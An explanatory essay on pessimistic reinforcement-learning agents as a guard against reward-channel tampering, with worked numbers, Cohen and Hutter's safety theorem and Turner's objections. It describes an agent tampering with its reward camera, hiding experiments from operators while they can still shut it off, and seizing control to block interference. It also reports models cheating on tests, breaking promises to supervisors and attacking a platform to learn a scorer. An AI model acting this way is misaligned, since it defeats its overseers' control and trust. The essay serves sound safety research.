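# Pessimism over plausible world models as a guard against agents testing their reward channel

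## Why a reward-seeking agent would test its reward channel

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions, observes the results and receives a numerical reward. Its task is to find the actions that bring the most reward over time. Designers try to set the reward so that the agent earns it by doing a particular job, such as winning at Go or running a factory line, and leave the agent to learn how.

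In the physical world, reward reaches an agent through a physical process called the reward channel. For example, a camera reads a display or a person types a score, and a memory cell holds the result. An agent that could interfere with this channel might collect high reward while neglecting its job. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the danger as a gap between observed reward, the number that reaches the agent, and intended reward, the number that would encourage the agent to do the job. Tampering, as the paper uses the term, can mean rewriting the program that computes the reward or corrupting the information that feeds it. It excludes gaming, where the agent leaves the channel alone and exploits a badly chosen reward.

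An agent would have to learn whether interfering with its reward channel increases its reward, and an action taken to learn this is a tampering experiment. One proposed guard is to make the agent pessimistic, so that it plans for the worst case among the world models it finds most plausible and may decline the experiment. How strong this guard must be depends on how much incentive the agent would have to run the experiment without it.

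### World models and the ideal agent

A world model is a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent. Given the history so far and the next action, it supplies a probability for each observation and reward that might come next. An agent that does not know which world model is true can hold many of them at once, each with a weight. Experience then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule: multiply each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and rescale so that the weights again sum to 1. In the notation of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the posterior weight of a world model $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ is

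$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k),$$

where $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight, the one the model had before any experience, and $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward at step $k$. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment.

A policy is a rule that picks an action from the history so far. Its value in a world model is its expected total future reward there, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 plans for the long term. Lowering $\gamma$ makes it more myopic, until near 0 it considers little beyond the next reward. An expected-reward maximizer averages each policy's value over all its world models, using the posterior weights, and follows the policy with the highest average.

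AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the limiting case of this recipe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as treating every computable environment and reward function as a hypothesis and giving simpler ones exponentially more prior weight. No computer can run it exactly. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it more as a formal definition than an algorithm, and theorists use it to study what reward maximization would involve if computing power were unlimited.

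Suppose AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it whenever they like what it does. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that AIXI would use its intelligence to gain control of the button, since controlling the signal earns more reward than working out what the programmers want. This is plausible, but it assumes the agent has already concluded that the button is the source of reward. Reward might instead come from the programmers' approval, with the button only reporting it, and an agent that has only its own experience to go on has no obvious way to tell which is true.

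### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from that uncertainty. They set aside the problem of measuring what people care about by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward.

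After a while, at least two world models fit the agent's record of rewards. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera captures. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means near it. In other proximal models, reward follows the signal on a wire or the contents of a memory cell, but two models are enough for the argument.

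As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward correctly. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor at each step, so the ratio between the weights never changes, and ordinary experience can't show the agent which model is right. An agent that starts out three times as confident in the distal model as in the proximal one will still be three times as confident after a million such steps.

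In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and colleagues describe how an agent could test the distal model, which predicts that reward equals the number on the box, against the proximal model, which predicts that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The software reads the paper and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the distal model predicted the wrong reward, its weight collapses. From then on the agent plans with the proximal model, so it tries to control what the camera sees.

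A test that separates the reward signal from its source will always favour the signal, because the agent's program treats whatever number arrives as reward. The designers know this, but the agent does not. The paper's central point is that a single easy observation can refute the hypothesis the designers hoped the agent would adopt, while no observation can refute the hypothesis that their goal was the sending of the reward itself.

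In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, a host asked, roughly, whether the designers could run the experiment first and teach the agent to disregard it. Suppose they hold up sheets of paper during training and press a button meaning "this reward does not count". The proximal model needs only a small amendment to fit this training: reward is what the camera sees, except while somebody is pressing the button. Cohen allowed that enough exceptions might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would give it almost no weight, and said that others should look into whether this could work. It would work by changing the agent's prior, since evidence alone cannot rule out the proximal model.

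### Six assumptions

The paper's full conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in its own reward, with catastrophic results for people. It rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human would.
2. An advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
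3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the distal model and against the proximal one.
4. Some experiment can tell the two models apart, and it costs little according to both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it off.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at a game, if winning is possible.

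The tampering experiment needs only the first four assumptions. The last two concern what happens afterwards. A sheet of paper in front of a camera, or a maximum value written over a memory cell, works only until somebody reverses it. An agent that plans over a long future therefore gains by making sure nobody can interfere, and there is no natural point at which it has done enough. In the interview, Cohen imagined an agent with only a one-in-a-million chance of missing maximal reward that would still act to cut that risk tenfold. The Conversation article extends this reasoning to competition with humanity for every joule of usable energy. That is a much stronger claim than that the agent would run the test, and one can accept the weaker claim while doubting the last two assumptions.

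Whether Assumption 3 holds depends heavily on the setting. Cohen's counterexample is a chess program. The hypothesis "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than one that involves planet Earth, a computer on it, and a memory cell recording who won. An agent that has only seen chessboards would give the second hypothesis so little weight that testing it would waste moves. The first hypothesis's advantage in simplicity shrinks if the agent's work already requires a detailed model of cameras, computers and people, because a reward that runs through a camera then takes few extra words to describe.

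Assumption 4 fails for a sufficiently myopic agent. If only the next five rewards matter to the agent, giving up one of them for information is a large sacrifice. Assumption 2 can fail by design, as it does for the theoretical pessimistic agent in Cohen's 2020 paper with Hutter. Cohen expected ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy Assumption 2 unless someone deliberately prevents it.

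### What one test is worth

Even a slight suspicion that the proximal model is true can make a test worthwhile. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and does not discount future reward. Ordinary work gives a reward of 0.8 per step under either model. At any step, the agent can instead cover the display with a sheet of paper that has a 1 written on it. The reward for that step is 1 if the proximal model is true and 0 if the distal model is true. If the agent does this on the first step, it learns which model is right and acts on that knowledge for the remaining 999 steps.

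If the proximal model is true, the agent keeps the display covered and collects 1 at every step, for a total of 1,000. If the distal model is true, it has lost one step's pay and goes back to work, for a total of 999 × 0.8 = 799.2. Never testing yields 800 under both models. Suppose the agent puts 1% of its weight on the proximal model and 99% on the distal one:

| | Total if the distal model is true | Total if the proximal model is true | Expected total |
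|---|---|---|---|
| Never test | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Test once, then act on the result | 799.2 | 1,000 | 801.2 |

An expected-reward maximizer runs the test, although it is 99% confident that the test will reduce its reward, because it could lose only 0.8 and could gain 200. The break-even weight $p$ on the proximal model solves $200p = 0.8(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.8/200.8$, or about 0.4%.

The break-even point falls as the horizon grows. With $N$ steps ahead, the possible gain is $0.2N$ and the possible loss is still 0.8, so the test is worthwhile whenever the odds on the proximal model exceed $4/N$. That requires a weight above 44% for a horizon of five steps, but only above 0.0004% for a million. This is why myopic agents are exempt, and it also puts a figure on the "large bias" in Assumption 3. Under a simplicity prior of AIXI's type, each additional bit in a model's description halves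 its weight. If these two models were the only candidates, the proximal one would have to be about 8 bits longer than the distal one to make the test not worthwhile over 1,000 steps, and about 18 bits longer over a million. Eighteen bits is very little text, and the chess program's proximal model would need far more extra description than that, which is why Cohen is willing to exempt the program.

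The example also assumes that nobody reacts, which favours testing. If operators noticed the covered display and switched the agent off for good, it would lose nearly all its future reward under either model. At 1% weight on the proximal model, the expected gain from testing is 1.2 out of 800, so a 0.15% chance of shutdown would cancel it. Operators could also discourage testing by uncovering the display after ten steps and letting work resume. The most the agent could gain would then drop from 200 to 2, and the break-even weight would rise to 29%. Supervision therefore deters this agent, provided the supervisors can see the experiment. Cohen answers that a brilliant experimenter will usually find a test with a low expected loss even when such reactions are counted. He reasons that an agent seeking long-term reward would avoid anything that looks bad for as long as people can still turn it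 off.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

The argument above applies to an agent that chooses actions for the reward it expects from them. Alex Turner, a researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, denies that training normally produces such an agent. Most present-day systems have no component that computes expected reward over a set of world models. They have a neural network and a training algorithm that adjusts the network after each reward to make the preceding behaviour more likely. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought, and that there is no reason to expect the resulting agent to care about reward.

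In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it does so, the network's thoughts, or their equivalent, are about rubbish and bins, and the reward strengthens those thoughts. Later the AI may come to model the button correctly. Turner argues that it would still have no motive to seize the button, because thoughts about pressing it never led to reward and so were never strengthened. It would even have a motive to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the AI care about buttons, and the rubbish would then go uncollected. Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce reward-seekers, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

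Turner's essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly and use no explicit model of the environment. Turner exempts AIXI, granting that it is explicitly a reward-maximizer, but denies that real training approaches AIXI in the limit. The pessimistic agent is also a reward-maximizer by construction, so Turner's objection concerns how relevant theorems about such agents are to the systems people train, not whether the theorems are true.

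In the interview, Cohen addressed the objection with the example of an agent that faces a long series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To do well, it must spend the first rounds working out what raises the score and the later rounds raising it. Such an agent treats the score as evidence about what it should be doing, and for Cohen this is all that pursuing reward means. The agent will act the same way whether it "really" cares about the score or has some further reason for chasing it. He added that a system which accumulates reward far better than any human could is unlikely to do so without trying. A comment under the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a smaller example. A network trained by REINFORCE, one of the simple algorithms Turner had in mind, can learn to abandon an option after about five failures, because that is how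 much evidence it takes to conclude that the payoffs have switched. The training algorithm contains no model of an environment, but the network it produces behaves as a Bayesian planner whose target is reward.

When Turner says that an agent simply wants to win at chess, Cohen would say that it is convinced of the distal model. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but Cohen prefers his own because it makes clear that the good outcome requires an enormous bias in favour of one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. On this reading, Turner is disputing Assumption 3 and maintains that training normally supplies the bias. The video games show that some agents must learn what counts as success while they act, but not that such an agent would count a covered camera as success. An agent might explore a new game thoroughly and never consider interfering with the machine that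 runs it. Whether training tends to produce agents like that is an empirical question.

The evidence from language models is mixed. They often cheat on tests, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected answers. Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, classifies this as finding an unintended solution to the task rather than pursuing the reward signal. Turner notes that when Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner also withdraws the 2022 argument that reward-directed thinking could not take hold early in training because the agent would not yet know what reward was. Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen thoughts about reward they already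 have. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than before, but still does not expect it from ordinary training.

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published a more direct measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, changes its behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prize honesty; the other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then took a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool but cannot finish the task without it. With a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, the copy that expected a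 reward for completion broke its promise 87% of the time and the other copy 9%. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In companion tests on coding style, the models also followed the grader more as training went on, while their deference to other authorities changed comparatively little.

This result is hard to reconcile with an agent whose training never gave it any interest in reward. It also comes close to meeting Turner's own criterion. In the 2022 essay, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and the late copy that expected a reward for honesty usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. Expected reward may not be the whole reason, though, because the researchers suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient and so pushed both copies towards keeping the promise.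 The definition that Højmark and colleagues use also covers models that please the grader only as a means to something else, and they warn that a model may seek reward in one kind of situation and not in another. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that cheating does not always indicate reward-seeking, since a model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without considering how it will be scored. As evidence for the 2022 argument, the experiment's largest gap is that the researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader, whereas the agent with the sheet of paper seeks them out itself.

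Something closer to that happened the same month, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. This is evidence that the agents were interested in scoring, but METR was not studying pessimistic agents, so it does not show whether pessimism would have restrained that interest.

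## How the pessimistic agent chooses, and when it declines the test

The expected-reward maximizer covers the display because it averages over its world models, and a 1% chance of gaining 200 outweighs a 99% chance of losing 0.8. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent holds the same kind of world models and updates their posterior weights by the same rule, but it judges each policy only by the plausible world model in which that policy does worst.

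### From posterior weights to an action

The designers choose a pessimism level β between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent then does the following:

1. It ranks its world models by posterior weight, given everything that has happened so far.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking, one at a time, and stops as soon as their combined weight exceeds β. These models form the plausible set.
3. For each policy, it works out the expected future reward in every model in the set and keeps the lowest figure. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
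4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value and takes the action that this policy prescribes.

In symbols, if $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the plausible set at step $t$ and $V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world model $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, the agent follows

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose four models hold 60%, 25%, 12% and 3% of the posterior weight, and β is 0.95. The top two total only 85%, so the agent adds the third, which brings the total to 97%. It then stops and ignores the 3% model, however bad the outcomes that model predicts. Weight doesn't matter within the set, so a bad outcome predicted by the 12% model can rule out a policy as effectively as one predicted by the 60% model.

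The worst model may differ from one policy to the next, so the agent does not assume that any single model is true. It is pessimistic only about which model is true, not about chance outcomes within a model. If a model predicts that an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the agent values that action at 0.5 under that model. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen called this the worst case "within reason", because every model in the set has to fit the agent's past observations fairly well.

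### When the agent asks its mentor

An agent that is pessimistic about anything unfamiliar would explore very little. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. The agent is not given the mentor's policy, so it keeps a separate set of mentor models, each a policy the mentor might be following, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts.

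To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights. This technique is called Thompson sampling. The agent then compares three numbers:

- $X$ is the value of following the sampled mentor model in the sampled world model.
- $Y$ is the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy.
- $Z$ is a positive random number, drawn afresh at each step.

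The agent asks the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. Cohen and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1, and suggest a uniform distribution between 0 and 2 as one option for $Z$. With $X = 0.9$ and $Y = 0.6$, the agent would ask whenever $Z$ is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. The agent is more likely to ask when the mentor might add more value.

The agent also asks whenever its pessimistic value $Y$ is 0. Rewards are never negative, so this means that for every policy open to the agent, some plausible model predicts no further reward. Cohen and Hutter require the rewards that people actually give to stay above a small positive minimum, so that this happens only finitely often.

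When the agent asks for help, the mentor chooses the action, whatever prompted the agent to ask. For example, the agent with the camera might sample the proximal model together with a mentor model in which the mentor covers the display. That pair predicts a reward of 1 per step, compared with 0.8 for ordinary work, so the agent has a 10% chance of asking. The real mentor then presumably does ordinary work, so the agent's suspicion that tampering would yield more reward leads it to ask the mentor and not to tamper.

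### An optimist with the sign changed

The pessimistic agent is adapted directly from an optimistic one. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) studied an agent that scores each policy by its highest value across an arbitrary finite set of environments. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead uses the policy's lowest value across the plausible set.

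Pessimism leads an agent to avoid uncertain options that an optimist would try. Sunehag and Hutter give an example with three options, whose returns lie between 0 and 0.3, between 0.7 and 0.8, and between 0.2 and 0.85. The optimist takes the option that might return 0.85 and so learns its actual value. A pessimist would take the option that returns at least 0.7 and learn nothing about the others.

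Sunehag and Hutter derive their agents from axioms about accepting and rejecting bets. The strictest axioms include a symmetry condition, under which an agent finds a bet acceptable exactly when it finds the opposite bet rejectable. An agent that obeys these axioms behaves as if it had one probability distribution and maximized expected reward. Weakening the symmetry condition allows an agent to hold a set of distributions. The optimist accepts a bet if it is favourable under at least one of them, while the pessimist accepts only if it is favourable under all of them.

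The tampering experiment in the 1,000-step example is a bet of this kind. It loses 0.8 if the distal model is true and wins 200 if the proximal model is true. The pessimist refuses the bet when both models are in its set. It would also refuse the opposite bet, which wins 0.8 or loses 200. An expected-reward maximizer would always be willing to take one of the two bets.

Engineers used worst-case planning long before the pessimistic agent was proposed. In 1994 Matthias Heger described a learning method that maximizes the worst return that could occur, even through bad luck. In 2003 Chris Gaskett found in experiments that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In later work on robust control, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui limited the worst case to models within some error tolerance of an estimated one. The agent's plausible set limits the worst case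 in the same way, and β sets how wide the set is.

Cohen and Hutter object that the robust methods assume approximate knowledge of how the environment responds in every state. An agent would have to enter the failure states it is supposed to avoid to get that knowledge. Their own agent needs only a set of world models that includes the true one, though that set may have to be enormous.

The mentor gives the agent a way to proceed when pessimism rules out every action, a problem Sunehag and Hutter left open. They considered an agent that first rules out every action that would be disastrous in at least one environment in its set, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In their test case, one of two actions leads to the lowest reward for ever and the other to the highest, and the agent can't tell which is which, so the pessimistic stage rules out both. If the lowest reward is zero, Cohen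 and Hutter's agent would assign every policy a pessimistic value of zero and ask its mentor.

### The 1,000-step example again

In the 1,000-step example, ordinary work pays 0.8 per step and a covered display pays 1 or 0, depending on the model. With both models in the plausible set, the pessimistic agent compares the figures in the last column:

| | Total if the distal model is true | Total if the proximal model is true | Lowest total |
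|---|---|---|---|
| Never test | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Test once, then act on the result | 799.2 | 1,000 | 799.2 |
| Keep the display covered throughout | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The agent never tests. Neither postponing the test nor lengthening the horizon changes this. Under the distal model, a test reduces reward by 0.8 whenever it takes place. Over a million steps the possible gain grows to 200,000, but only under the proximal model, and the agent evaluates the test under the distal model.

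Cohen and Hutter use the example of a keyboard in Oxford. In one model, reward depends on which keys somebody presses, and in the other it depends on how satisfied the operators are. The operators would be dissatisfied if the agent took over the keyboard, so the satisfaction model sets a low upper bound on the pessimistic value of doing so. Cohen and Hutter describe this argument as informal and unsettled, and they ask readers to demand more rigour of it than of the worrying argument it answers.

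### When the distal model drops out

Cohen and Hutter say that β must be large enough for the set to include both models. For the refusal itself, the distal model is the one that has to be there. Four cases show how its presence depends on the weights and on β:

| Weight on the proximal model | β | Plausible set | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | distal only | works |
| 30% | 0.95 | both | works |
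| 97% | 0.95 | proximal only | covers the display |
| 97% | 0.98 | both | works |

An expected-reward maximizer would test in all four cases, since its break-even weight is about 0.4%. In the 1% case, the pessimistic agent refuses because it has discarded the proximal model and plans as if the distal one were certain, so pessimism doesn't affect the choice. Even with a β close to 0, it would refuse as long as the distal model ranks first. Pessimism starts to matter when the proximal model outweighs the distal one, and it no longer prevents the test when the proximal model's weight exceeds β.

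In the 97% case with β at 0.95, more experience of ordinary work would not bring the distal model back into consideration, because it leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged. The designers have to set β high enough for whatever prior the agent starts with. Under a simplicity prior, the weights are 97% and 3% if the proximal model's description is five bits shorter than the distal model's. A β of 0.95 tolerates a difference of about 4.2 bits, 0.98 about 5.6 bits, and 0.999 about 10 bits. Each further bit requires roughly halving the gap between β and 1.

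Having several proximal models makes this harder. Suppose reward might follow the camera image (40%), the signal on a wire (33%) or the contents of a memory cell (23%), which leaves 4% for the distal model. The three proximal models have a combined weight of 96%, so at β = 0.95 the agent excludes the distal model, although no single proximal model has half the weight. The agent is certain to include the distal model only if that model's weight is at least 1 − β.

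In a post introducing the agent, Cohen suggests from intuition that this sort of refusal needs a much lower β than the safety theorem does. That seems right when the distal model is a leading candidate, but the figures above give less reason for confidence when it isn't.

### When the test is free

The agent in the example declines the test because it would lose 0.8 of a total reward of 800. Suppose it can hold the paper in front of the camera with one arm and keep working with the other. In the distal model, the paper changes nothing, so the agent still receives a reward of 0.8 for that step and the total is 800. In the proximal model, the total is 1,000, as before. The lowest total is then 800 whether or not the agent tests, so it is indifferent.

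Cohen and Hutter break ties arbitrarily, so nothing in the definition prevents the agent from running the free test. If it does, the result will remove the distal model from the plausible set, whatever β is, and the agent will have no reason left to uncover the display. Designers could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of ordinary work, but that would not help if the distal model predicted even a tiny gain from the test.

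The keyboard example has the same weak point. Under the satisfaction model, the agent is deterred because the operators would object to the test, but they can't object to a test they never notice. Cohen and colleagues' 2022 argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can find a test with little loss under both models. The pessimistic agent declines the test if the distal model predicts any loss, whether a billionth or 0.8, but a predicted loss of zero does not deter it. That leaves little margin for safety if the agent is good at designing experiments.

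### Which assumption the pessimist breaks

Cohen argues that the pessimistic agent escapes the 2022 argument by breaking its second assumption, that an advanced agent understands the downsides and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. A myopic agent refuses the test because it uses up too much of the future the agent cares about, but the pessimistic agent can refuse even when it cares about a million steps and the test uses up very few of them. For example, when the proximal model holds 97% of the weight and β is 0.98, the pessimistic agent turns down an expected gain of about 194.

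The pessimistic agent still seeks information when doing so raises its worst-case total reward. Suppose it has two levers, 1,000 steps, and two models in its set. In one model, the left lever gives a reward of 1 per step and the right lever gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed. If the agent always pulls the same lever, its worst total is 0. If it tries the left lever once and switches when it gets nothing, its worst total is 999, so it runs this experiment.

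The agent declines the tampering experiment because ordinary work yields 800 in both models, and no result of the test could improve on that in the worst case. The refusal therefore depends on ordinary work being fairly good in every plausible model.

More pessimism can make the agent less safe. Suppose the agent gives 60% of the weight to the distal model, 39% to the ordinary proximal model, and 1% to a third model, in which reward follows the camera and will stop permanently unless the agent covers the display on the next step. This third model is contrived, but it fits all past rewards. At β = 0.95, the agent ignores it and works. At β = 0.995, the agent includes it in the set of models it considers. The lowest total reward across the set is then 0 for ordinary work but still 799.2 for testing immediately, so the agent tests.

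One benign model in the set is enough to stop the agent from running the test only if no alarmist model in the set makes ordinary work look worse than the test. Cohen and Hutter have two possible answers to this problem. Cohen expects the mentor's demonstrations to give the agent enough experience for all its top models to be roughly right about the effects of normal actions, and an alarmist model would have to fit that experience to stay in the set. A still higher β could also bring in a model that predicts no reward ever again after tampering, the kind of model their safety theorem relies on. Every option would then score zero, and the agent would ask its mentor.

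### Missing probability in AIXI

Later work on AIXI arrives at a worst-case rule in a different way. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some of them stop producing predictions partway through. No algorithm can filter these out in advance, so the probabilities AIXI gives to possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the agent simply doesn't know what happens in those cases, so any way of assigning the missing probability is possible.

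Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that assumes any probability missing from its predictions goes to the worst possible outcome. Suppose it gives a 50% probability to a next reward of 1 and 30% to a next reward of 0, with 20% missing. In the worst case the missing 20% also brings a reward of 0, so the expected reward is 0.5. Standard AIXI also gets 0.5, because it counts missing probability as contributing nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case rule always gives the same values as standard AIXI if rewards are never negative and can be zero.

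When zero is not among the possible rewards, assuming the worst can make the agent take more risks. In one example, a safe action pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction. Each step counts for half as much as the one before. If the end means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If the end means ignorance, the lowest reward the agent considers possible afterwards is 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

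Wyeth and Hutter's rule takes the minimum only over the missing probability, so it does not make AIXI cautious in the way the pessimistic agent is. AIXI still averages over rival world models, each weighted by its simplicity. In the 1,000-step example, the distal and proximal models both make complete predictions, so no probability is missing, and the agent compares 801.2 with 800 and runs the test. It would decline the test only if its programs were more likely to stop producing output after a test than after ordinary work. An extra 0.15% of missing probability would be enough in this example, but there is no theoretical reason to expect it. Wyeth and Hutter say that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism about it, and they suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 might be better.

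## What is proved about unprecedented events, and whether tampering is one

In the 1,000-step example, the pessimistic agent refuses the test only if the distal model is in the plausible set and predicts a loss. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem relies instead on a different world model, which matches the truth except that it predicts reward will stop forever once a particular event has happened.

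### The theorem

Cohen and Hutter define an event $E$ as a set of histories that each end with an action. The event happens at step $t$ if the history so far, together with the action at step $t$, belongs to the set. $E$ can describe an action, such as "the agent presses this button", or its likely consequences, such as "given everything so far, this action will probably put a sheet of paper in front of the camera". $E$ is unprecedented until it first happens.

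Theorem 11 limits the chance that the agent will be the one to make $E$ happen for the first time:

$$P\big[\text{at every step, if } E \text{ is unprecedented, the agent does not cause it}\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The model that predicts no reward after $E$ is $\mu_E$, and $c_E$ is its prior weight divided by that of $\mu$. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, and designers can bring it as close to 1 as they like by raising β. The one exception is that $E$ may still happen at a step where the mentor chose the action. In a comment on the post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Rohin Shah gave the example of a big red button, which the agent will probably never press unless it has seen the mentor press it.

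### Why causing the event is worth nothing

Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ assign the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the ratio between their weights stays at $c_E$, just as the ratio between the distal and proximal models stays fixed during ordinary work. Here the fixed ratio helps the designers, because no amount of good experience can reduce the agent's suspicion about $E$.

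Suppose that $\mu_E$ is in the plausible set and that some policy would cause $E$ at the next step. Under $\mu_E$ that policy earns nothing from then on, so its pessimistic value is 0, however much reward the other models predict. The agent prefers any policy with a pessimistic value above 0 and asks its mentor if there is none, so it does not cause $E$ itself.

In the 1,000-step example, let $E$ be "the agent covers the display". Under $\mu_E$, covering it immediately yields a total of 0, covering it after 500 steps of work yields 400, and never covering it yields 800. The test in which the agent keeps working while it holds up the paper also yields 0, so adding $\mu_E$ breaks the tie between this test and ordinary work.

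The true environment in this example is a proximal model, since covering the camera would in fact deliver a reward of 1. $\mu_E$ is that proximal model with a clause added, so the proof holds even if the distal model has no weight left. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explained the idea informally, saying that if the agent considers enough hypotheses, then for any novel course of action, one of them will predict that it does not lead to high reward.

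### How far the true model's weight can fall

The proof must still show that $\mu_E$ stays in the plausible set. The models outside the set have a combined weight below $1-\beta$, so any model with weight above $1-\beta$ must be inside. The weight of $\mu_E$ is $c_E$ times the weight of $\mu$, so $\mu_E$ stays in the set as long as the weight of $\mu$ stays above $(1-\beta)/c_E$. The true model tends to gain weight as evidence comes in, but a run of misleading observations can temporarily favour another model.

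To bound the damage, Cohen and Hutter show that 1 divided by the weight of $\mu$ is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. For example, suppose a coin is fair and two models have equal weight, the true one and a rival that gives heads a probability of 90%. The inverse weight of the true model starts at 2. Heads would cut the true model's weight to about 36% and raise the inverse to 2.8, while tails would raise the weight to about 83% and cut the inverse to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected inverse is the average of 2.8 and 1.2, which is 2.

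By Doob's martingale inequality, a martingale that is never negative has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$ times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain this as a bet. If the inequality failed, you could buy a share in the martingale, sell it if its price ever rose by a factor of $c$, and make a profit on average, which is impossible with a fair price. So the weight of $\mu$ has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value. This holds for every policy, so the agent cannot raise this chance above 1% through its choice of actions.

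Setting $c = c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ gives the theorem.

### What the bound requires of β

Suppose that $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$, that $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-10}$, and that the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure. Then

$$1-\beta\;\le\;0.01\times 2^{-20}\times 2^{-10}\;\approx\;9.3\times10^{-12},$$

so β has to begin with eleven nines. The proof shows where this figure comes from. $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of about $9.3\times10^{-10}$, and the designers need it to stay in the set even if its weight falls almost a hundredfold. By comparison, a β of 0.98 was enough to keep the distal model in the set when the proximal model held 97% of the weight.

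These inputs are generous. The theorem allows any prior, but under a simplicity prior $c_E$ depends on how much code it takes to recognize $E$ and then set reward to zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if a similar modification adds $\Delta$ bits to a program, the modified model has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Twenty bits is less than three characters of text. If recognizing $E$ took 1,000 bits, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-306}$. As with the proximal model, the extra code can be short when $\mu$ already contains a detailed model of the room, but identifying one object inside a simulation of the world could still easily take more than twenty bits.

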